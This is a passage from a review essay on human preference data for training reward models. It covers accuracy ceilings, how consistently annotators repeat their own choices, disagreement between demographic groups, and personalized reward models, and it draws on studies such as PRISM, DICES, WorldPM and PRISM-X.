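accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, ten times as much data adds about 3.5 points, and ten times as many parameters add about 1.6. The formula can't hold forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but a model at its ceiling would have stopped improving. The pattern was less regular on other data, including OpenAI's summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

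On about 320 pairs that both researchers and crowdworkers had judged, Anthropic's largest model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. It also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual errors, much as a majority vote does.

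The probabilities these models gave were often well calibrated, too. When a model trained only on helpfulness data gave a reply an 80 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 80 percent of the time. Calibration makes the scores more useful for training but doesn't show that the model has reached the accuracy ceiling. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, but one who looks at the clouds can predict more accurately which days will be rainy.

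### Which kinds of judgment improve with scale

If larger models and more data kept improving predictions except where people's tastes differ, that would suggest a ceiling on predictions there. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *WorldPM*. They built 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, treating the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. They then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on the pairs and tested them on three kinds of comparison.

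On adversarial tests, which contain replies with planted errors or well-written replies that miss the question, more training data reduced the prediction error for models of every size. On objective tests, where one answer is correct, the smallest model didn't improve on any test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some, and the largest improved on all. On subjective tests, which used votes from the Chatbot Arena website, expert labels from HelpSteer2 and labels from GPT-4, the error soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well on these tests.

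Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' style preferences didn't match the subjective labels. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many Arena voters and GPT-4 favored longer or more heavily formatted answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labeled tests. But more training data still didn't help, and the adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, so style can't be the whole explanation.

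The flat curves don't establish a ceiling, because the training labels and the test labels came from different people doing different things. Stack Exchange users vote for useful answers to technical questions, and a model can keep getting better at predicting their votes without learning anything more about Arena users. Further training on other preference data did improve accuracy on the Arena votes. After adjustment for style, that accuracy ranged from about 63 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model with 7,000 added comparisons to 69 percent for the 72-billion-parameter model with 800,000 added comparisons and the forum training.

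Some preferences carry over between groups. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted 62.9 percent of the Arena choices, compared with 62.8 percent for a model trained on the whole site. A model trained on Reddit votes predicted only 55.1 percent.

### Two reward models on the same labels

Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is a simple way to find out whether the weaker one has reached the ceiling. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DualEval*, using human votes from Arena and leaving out ties. One was Arena's own 32-billion-parameter model, whose training data included more than five million human comparisons. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model with 8 billion parameters.

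| Type of request | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model was 6 to 17 points behind. The 6-point gap could be largely chance, with only 200 pairs, but the others are too large for that. On everyday requests, the public model predicted 59.6 percent of the votes, and another model predicted nearly 15 points more. Someone who had tested only the public model might have blamed its score on the subjectivity of the votes.

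The comparison doesn't show why Arena's model did better, because the two models differ in size, amount of training data and whose choices they were trained on. Arena's model was probably trained on the choices of people much like those whose votes it later predicted. Some of its advantage may come from fitting Arena users' formatting preferences, and that part might disappear with other annotators. But even that part shows that the other model's accuracy on these votes was below the ceiling.

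A reward model's accuracy can also be used to estimate a minimum for how often people would agree. Arena's model scored 87.5 percent on the mathematics pairs, so the ceiling there must be at least that high. By the bounds, this requires two voters to agree at least 78 percent of the time, though with only 120 pairs, a safer minimum is about 70 percent. A developer can use the same calculation on datasets with one label per pair, where nobody can measure agreement directly.

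### The 71.4 percent bound on research reports

The ceiling of up to 83 percent for the deep-research data applies to predicting one expert's choice. But the researchers' model, which scored 65.7 percent, had to predict the majority vote of three experts. For that task, the same agreement rate is consistent with a ceiling between 71 and 92 percent, so the model could be about 6 to 26 points below the best possible accuracy.

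Other results in the paper make it hard to attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. The researchers trained their 30-billion-parameter model on only about 4,500 pairs, compared with Arena's five million. Training raised its accuracy from 58.5 percent, when it was simply prompted to write rubrics, to 65.7 percent. GPT-5 scored between 60 and 61 percent without special training. These figures are not evidence that a larger model or another 50,000 comparisons would fail to help. The test set had only about 565 pairs, so the 65.7 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

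The researchers could test their explanation with the labels they already have. The three experts split two to one on about 42 percent of the pairs. If the ceiling is 71 percent, the majority choice on those pairs is random, and a perfect predictor would match it only half the time. If the ceiling is 92 percent, a perfect predictor would match it 83 percent of the time. A model that scored clearly above 50 percent on those pairs would rule out the 71 percent ceiling.

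*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports how well models' scores correlated with people's ratings on 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. For one small Llama model, the correlation was 0.43 on all the pairs and 0.25 on the 60 percent with the most disagreement. For one large reward model, it fell from 0.25 to 0.11 as the researchers narrowed the set toward disputed pairs. Both models predicted ratings less well where people disagreed more, but the remaining correlation suggests that people still tended to prefer one answer in many disputed pairs.

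### The same rate from different causes

The deep-research experts disagreed on 28.6% of pairs, but that figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency and how much from lasting differences between them. Comparing subjects doesn't settle this either. The lower agreement on arts reports might mean that experts' tastes vary more in the arts, that the reports were harder to compare and so experts wavered more, or that the queries were vaguer about what the reader wanted.

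Discussion can remove disagreement without showing what caused it. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This may be because someone pointed out an error the others had missed, because the group settled how much a summary's length should count, or because some people deferred to a colleague. In the MT-Bench study, judges who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its verdict and called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases, but they were willing to change their own choice in only 34 percent. Those willing to switch may have noticed a mistake or may never have had a firm preference.

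A developer could mistake low agreement for a sign of careless raters. Agreement on the video ratings in *IsoVRBench* was 59.4 percent, not far above guessing, but the choices within each pass through the 240 comparisons ranked the three video generators consistently. Agreement was low because the rankings differed from one pass to the next.

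## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same pair twice, although repeats give the most direct evidence about noise. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language processing research, found that papers seldom report how often annotators agree with themselves, although agreement between annotators is a standard measure. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), a paper on hate speech labels, notes that most annotation projects assume people's labels are stable over time, although human judgments rarely are. Evidence about repeated judgments of chatbot answers is therefore thin, and the most thorough experiment concerns a different kind of choice.

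### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to notes about the participant's life and preferences and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

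| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Test-retest agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ("much better") | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| Slight ("slightly better") | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The last column applies Cover and Hart's bounds to test-retest agreement to give the accuracy ceiling for a predictor that knows which option each person tends to prefer in each pair. For slight preferences, even that predictor would be wrong at least 29 percent of the time. In the study's main data, slight preferences outnumbered strong ones by 382 to 291. If the repeated pairs had contained the same mix, overall test-retest agreement would have been about 65 percent.

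These figures are very uncertain. The true rate for strong preferences could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 84 percent, and the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. All the repeats came from ten people, so one or two erratic participants could have moved the result a lot.

The rating scale also had a middle option, "about the same", which participants chose in 18 percent of the main judgments. A participant who preferred an answer the first time and chose the middle option the second time counted as inconsistent. If participants chose the middle option equally often in the retest, they preferred the same answer in about 83 percent of the cases where they preferred an answer both times.

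The researchers trained a model to predict the strong preferences of people who were not in its training data. It was right on 72.8 percent of 291 pairs, which they describe as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9 percent. But the bounds put the accuracy ceiling anywhere from 73.9 to 85 percent. The ceiling could be higher still, because the bounds assume that both choices are equally reliable, and the researchers had selected the first choice for being strong.

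Suppose each person leans one way on every pair and follows that leaning 80 percent of the time overall, but 90 percent of the time when they call their preference strong. They would then repeat a strong choice with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, and would repeat 68 percent of all choices. Both figures match the participants' actual rates. But a model that knew everyone's leanings would predict the strong choices with 90 percent accuracy, 17 points higher than the researchers' model.

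The model was right on 83.7 percent of the half of the pairs it was most confident about, which implies about 62 percent on the rest. The rest may include more close calls, or preferences the model hadn't learned. Asking the same people about those pairs again would help to show which.

The study can't show how much people differ from each other, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. A figure from another dataset can't replace the missing one either. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and subtracting that from 68 percent would give an impossible negative difference between people.

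### One choice repeated up to 20 times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that does allow the comparison. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The larger of the two studies included the 52 people who attended enough of its ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, among dozens of others, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

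On three pairs with an obvious answer, nearly everyone chose the same patient and people almost never changed their minds. The other three pairs were contested:

| Split between the patients | Two people agree | One person repeats a choice | Best accuracy without knowing who is choosing | Best accuracy knowing each person's leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–47 | 50% | About 80% | 53% | 86% |
| 63–37 | 53% | About 80% | 63% | 86% |
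| 72–28 | 60% | About 82% | 72% | 88% |

The last column is the study's own measure of stability, which is how often, on average, people made their more frequent choice. It slightly overstates the ceiling, since someone who made 20 choices by coin flip would score about 59 percent on average instead of 50. The agreement and repetition rates follow from the published averages and spreads.

On the evenly split pair, two people disagreed half the time. About 20 of those 50 percentage points came from people's own inconsistency and 30 from differences between people that lasted through the two weeks. Lasting differences made up somewhat more than half of the disagreement on all three contested pairs. On the most contested pair, a predictor without information about who was choosing could do barely better than chance, but one given each person's leaning could be right 86 percent of the time.

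The experiment probably overstates how consistent ordinary annotators are. Thirty of the 82 recruits dropped out or answered too little, the researchers discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check, and people may have remembered pairs they saw so often. Still, only 5 of the remaining 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the wavering. When people went against their usual choice on a contested pair, they took longer than when they followed it, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. A confirmation window let them correct slips, but they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people were less consistent on close decisions, where their own model gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry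 formula implies this pattern of noise, but each person needs their own scores.

People may waver partly because they change how they weigh the features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that, in the same data, many participants' weights shifted considerably from one session to the next. A conflict between objectives, such as years gained versus time spent waiting, would then show up as noise.

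But one session contains only 60 choices, too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured the effect of this imprecision by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of all possible pairs. Two models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule did so for only 89 percent. So about 11 of the 20 points of apparent change would have appeared even if nobody had changed their weights.

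### Answers without a settled preference

People who give different answers on different days may have no settled preference to report. Political scientists and psychologists have studied this for decades, and *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their ideas to preference data.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some policy questions had little relation to the answers they had given earlier. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to seem ignorant. When surveys add an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change a lot.

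A constructed preference is one that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the idea in a 1995 review. In a 1971 experiment on gambles, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Wording can also change people's choices, as when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

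Non-attitudes and constructed preferences would both count as noise in a retest, but they call for different responses. A developer loses nothing by discarding a non-attitude, because it contains no information about what someone wants. A constructed preference does contain some, because it reflects a consideration that the person cares about when they think of it. A more specific prompt might make the choice consistent.

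Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a request was. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

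They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the constructed preferences involved a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

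### How much the PRISM and PluriHarms results show

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical answers. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers, so the 19.9 percent figure isn't a measure of noise. The figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9 percent were inconsistent. The larger pool may include many cases in which one person scored several answers to the same question, where different scores would be expected.

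The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem because it comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of these differed in ways that should change the harm score. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29 percent of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person scored two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. That is good evidence that wording matters, but the average scores for the two requests also differed by 15 points, so many people may have seen a real difference between them.

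The 44 cases of identical answers don't have this problem, but the researchers selected them because the scores differed, so they show that large swings happen but not how often. The rate would be about 7 percent if all 547 consistent PRISM pairs were also exact repeats, and much higher if few of them were. Three of the 44 cases probably come from the greeting, since its three scores form three pairs.

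The classification is also partly circular. The researchers identified non-attitudes by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the coding was interpretive and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

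Scores and choices can also differ in how stable they are. A person in a bad mood might score every answer 20 points lower without changing which of two answers they prefer. But when two answers are similar in quality, a 5-point change in one answer's score could reverse the choice.

In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and compared votes from the full pool with votes from only the more consistent half. This half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so it isn't surprising that some verdicts changed.

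But this analysis counts people as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to how much their scores vary in general. It doesn't use repeated judgments, so someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious privacy violations could look inconsistent. Removing such people would remove a point of view, and the changed verdicts would reflect that loss as well as any reduction in noise. The researchers leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

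### Tasks on which people repeat themselves

Some annotators are consistent with themselves even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again later, with the order of the answers reversed. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical to the first rating and none differed by more than one point. Ratings by two different people differed by more than one point in 22 percent of comparisons.

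That suggests most of the larger disagreements were between people. However, the repeats came within a single session, sometimes only a dozen items after the original, so people may have remembered their ratings. Even if ratings moved by two points or more about 12 percent of the time, a sample of only 24 repeats could include no such moves. Deciding how similar two answers are may also be easier than deciding which is better.

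Researchers have found both mistakes and lasting differences between annotators in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose just one label 83 percent of the time, and the paper concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between individuals. But an annotator who feels sure of an answer can feel equally sure of a different one a month later.

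*VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to check their own labels and explanations on the same kind of task. Removing the labels they rejected on a second look raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing those that other annotators helped to reject raised it to 0.69. The first increase is evidence that some of the disagreement came from mistakes annotators could recognize themselves. The second is harder to interpret, since other annotators may reject a label just because they see the question differently.

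Consistency can also depend on which question someone is answering about the same text. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the role each segment plays in the story. The expert then repeated the work twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries fell in similar places each time, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. One reader is too few to generalize from, but the result is a reason not to use one test-retest figure for every kind of judgment.

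### The cost of repeats and what they miss

Most developers could afford to include some repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is too few to tell which annotators are unreliable. For someone who makes the same choice 80 percent of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 points. Combining all annotators' repeats would give a much better estimate of consistency across the dataset.

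*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking a person's consistency without repeating questions, by looking for cycles in their existing choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any one set of three answers is a weak test, since someone who chose by coin flip would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time. A cycle can also have a cause other than carelessness, as in the paper's example of someone who compares two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency.

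The average of many judgments can be very stable even if individuals change their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split their data into random halves and found that the average preferences in the two halves correlated at about 0.97. They caution that this correlation isn't a ceiling on how well anyone could predict human choices. Nor does it show that people want the same thing, because two random halves of a divided population would contain roughly the same mix of views.

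High test-retest agreement has a similar limitation. A person who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would be perfectly consistent. So would two people who always read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. These two would repeatedly disagree about the same pairs, and a retest would make all of their disagreement look like lasting differences between people. Yet they might want the same answers and differ only in how they read the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that personalizing the model would be the wrong remedy in that case, since the developer could define the word instead. To check for this, they suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same question differently.

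## Whether disagreement follows who the annotators are

If people have stable but different preferences about what a chatbot says, knowing who is judging should make their choices easier to predict. Researchers can test this with several datasets that record who gave each label. Age, race, gender and politics are usually only weakly related to people's judgments, and people in the same group still disagree a great deal. A person's past choices tend to predict their judgments better than demographics do, though the gains so far are small.

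### Dividing disagreement by group

Test-retest agreement separates people's own inconsistency from the differences between them. Group labels divide those differences further:

test-retest − agreement = (test-retest − within-group agreement) + (within-group agreement − agreement)

Within-group agreement is how often two people from the same group make the same choice, averaged over the groups. The last bracket is the part of the disagreement that group membership explains, and the one before it covers lasting differences between members of the same group. Without retests, researchers can calculate only the last bracket and can't separate individual taste from noise in the rest of the disagreement.

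Some of the clearest data come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, a tester had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating.

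Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one conversation that divided raters by race. A tester suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied that it would be there when the tester returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 16 called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. Predicting each rater's answer from the majority view of their racial group would be right for 67 percent of these 48 people, compared with 52 percent when using the majority view of both groups combined.

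Even in this conversation, most of the disagreement was within racial groups. Two people drawn at random from the 48 would disagree roughly 50 percent of the time, and race explains just under 6 of those 50 percentage points. Homan and colleagues chose the conversation to illustrate a large difference, so race probably explains less in a typical one.

A rater's job may matter too. Safety specialists at Google disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the specialist called the conversation unsafe and the majority didn't. The specialists may have stricter values, or may know rules the raters had never seen.

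Which groups matter also depends on the question. *GRASP* (2023), a method for measuring whether groups share a perspective, detected no association with age or gender alone in the same safety ratings. When it combined race and gender, White men agreed with each other most and Asian women least. But age mattered most in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study of chatbot preferences. Its 23,404 participants in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British people under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over.

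Ranks can exaggerate such differences because many of the models were too close to tell apart, and a small change in win rates can move a model several places. Older and younger people may also have talked about different topics in the conversations.

Weak group effects are common in research on attitudes. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used age, gender, education, income and left-right position to predict people's answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. Within countries, the median correlation between predictions and answers was 0.21, so these traits together explained about 4 percent of the variation. With two equal-sized groups and an evenly split yes-or-no question, a correlation of that size would mean that one group divides about 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. Two members of the same group would agree 52 percent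 of the time, and two members of different groups 48 percent. Few people would conclude from this that Europeans have no lasting opinions, so a weak link between demographics and preferences about chatbots isn't good evidence against pluralism in those preferences either.

Not all of the remaining disagreement reflects sincere differences in belief, however. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincerely held beliefs from errors and badly designed tasks. Cleaning the data can blur this distinction. For example, Homan and colleagues treated disagreeing unusually often with everyone else as one warning sign that a rater was unreliable, though they inspected these raters' answers before removing anyone.

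### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM links people's preferences between chatbot answers to detailed profiles of those people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. Participants described their backgrounds and how they wanted an AI to behave, then each held about six conversations with a selection of 21 models and scored the answers. They received no guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores.

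Identity had some influence on what people talked about. In a statistical model of conversation topics, 11 percent of the links between identity and topic were significant, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. But people from different backgrounds often asked about the same things. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants wrote nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when their prompts were practically the same, so differences in topic can't explain all of the disagreement.

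Model rankings also varied by region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Yet random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. No model suited most people. Among Americans, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favorite when it appeared with three others.

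Meta's Community Alignment project looked at variation within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) first surveyed 15,000 people from representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. For most prompts, one answer reflected traditional values and another secular ones, or one emphasized security and another self-expression. The other two were a balanced answer and a Llama model's default answer. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score on each dimension. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to what someone wants.

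The spread of scores doesn't show how much of the variation is lasting. Each person judged only about seven prompts on each dimension, so someone who picked at random among the three curated answers could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 on the scale of 0 to 1. If everyone in a country chose at random, their scores would cluster around "balanced" and spread into all four combinations, which is roughly the pattern in the survey. Comparing each person's choices on half the prompts with their choices on the other half would help separate lasting values from chance.

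The project's main dataset is well suited to such checks. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The median is 67 comparisons per person, versus 19 in PRISM, so researchers can study whether each person's choices follow a pattern. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also study how people differ on the same answers.

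### Predicting a particular person's choices

Research on personalized reward models tests whether someone's past choices help predict their next one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Its method has a language model guess why someone made each choice, test the guesses on the person's other choices, and write a short description of the person's tastes. The method also selects a few informative past choices as examples.

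They tried this with two kinds of predictor. One was a general language model they asked to judge which answer a user would prefer. The other was a reward model they had trained on thousands of choices from the same platform. The table gives results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the best version of the method in each case.

| Predictor | Users | Median pairs per person | Shared | Personalized | Gain |
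|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Chatbot Arena | 7 | 56.7% | 62.0% | 5.3 points |
| General language model | PRISM | 22 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 3.4 points |
| Trained reward model | Chatbot Arena | 7 | 71.5% | 72.2% | 0.7 points |
| Trained reward model | PRISM | 22 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 0.5 points |

The trained reward model's gains are within the margin of error, and with an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the descriptions lowered accuracy by about a point on both platforms. Training on other people's choices helped much more. On Chatbot Arena, the trained reward model beat the general one by 15 points before any personalization, so these users must have a lot in common.

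Past choices were also more useful than demographics. Giving the large general model a PRISM user's demographic details left its accuracy at 53.9 percent, about 4 points lower than when it was given examples of that user's choices. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by nearly 0.8 points for each additional past choice, up to 15, and five were enough to beat the shared version. People who had made 15 choices may have differed from those who had made only a few, so this trend may not hold for everyone.

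Ryan and colleagues filtered the benchmark, so it isn't a typical sample of preferences. They kept prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed, and they dropped PRISM pairs that a user had scored almost equally. *P-GenRM* (2026), a later personalized reward model, uses the same PRISM test set.

In 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants and had each person talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and another had also been trained to represent each person's tastes as a separate set of numbers. On a 100-point scale, people scored the pooled model 4.3 points above the original Llama model and the personalized one 5.8 points above it. Pooled training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement,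 and personalization added only 1.5 points. When people ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between the personalized and pooled versions wasn't statistically significant.

The participants' stated wishes appeared stable over those two years. When they saw their old descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed they still reflected their preferences. But many of the descriptions asked for things like factual accuracy and professionalism, which most people would endorse again.

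### Why a small gain says little

A personalized model can be only slightly more accurate than one shared by all users, even when users have two firmly opposed preferences. Suppose half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each person follows this preference 75 percent of the time when the answers differ in length. If every pair differs in length, 20 past choices per person are enough to identify almost everyone's preference, and personalization raises accuracy by nearly 25 points. If only one pair in ten differs in length, 20 choices include about two useful ones, and the gain is only about 1 point. Knowing each person's preference perfectly would raise the gain to 2.5 points, because the preference is irrelevant to the other nine pairs in ten.

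PRISM has both problems, because participants made few choices and many of the answers were alike. After the first turn of a conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and these later turns make up about 70 percent of those they rated. The developers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which left less room for differences in length and detail.

Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of similar answers using preferences they already knew. They had GPT-4o choose between PRISM's original answers according to one value at a time, such as tradition, and then trained models on those choices. The trained models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, even though the labels came from a single judge with a clear goal, because too few pairs of answers differed meaningfully on the value. In a separate test of 21 models, four sampled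 answers rarely included a traditional one.

The researchers then asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Models trained on choices between these answers beat the original models about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The Community Alignment dataset generated its answers the same way, so it should give personalized models more to learn from. But it may also make people look more divided than they are in ordinary use, where most answers don't differ in such obvious ways.

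An earlier experiment shows that personal opinions can matter when answers do differ. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and a reward model predicted each person's agreement from what that person had written. Sometimes the researchers secretly left out one or two people's opinions, and those people were more likely to reject the statement. People plainly disagree on these questions, so the effect may be smaller for requests such as recipes or travel advice.

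Gains on simulated users are much weaker evidence of pluralism. A developer typically gives a language model a short profile and has it choose as that person would. The profile determines the preferences, so a personalized model can succeed by working it out. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, expanded PRISM with AI judges to obtain 50 users' preferences for every prompt. Success on such data shows that a method can recover the rules behind the simulation, but real people may not follow those rules.

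In PRISM-X, simulated users often chose differently from the people they represented. GPT-4o read each participant's profile and the transcripts of their four conversations, but it picked their favorite model only 40.1 percent of the time, when chance would give 25 percent. Participants' own scores and rankings from the same session agreed on the favorite 68.8 percent of the time. Yet the models' overall popularity in the simulation had a 0.99 correlation with their popularity among participants, so a developer who checked only the averages would have thought the simulated users were realistic.

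### Training on different groups' ratings

Small differences between groups can affect a trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures changes in odds. If they are changes in odds, and half of women gave an answer a high toxicity rating, about 45 percent of men would do the same. Agreement within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

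The researchers then trained seven language models separately on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings led to less toxic answers than training on men's. Answers were more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. The differences were only 3 to 5 percentage points but were statistically significant.

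GPT-4o-mini scored all the results, which makes them harder to interpret. A model trained on conservatives' ratings may have learned what conservatives consider emotionally aware, and the AI judge may have given it lower scores for that. The scores show that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, but not whether members of each group would prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings.

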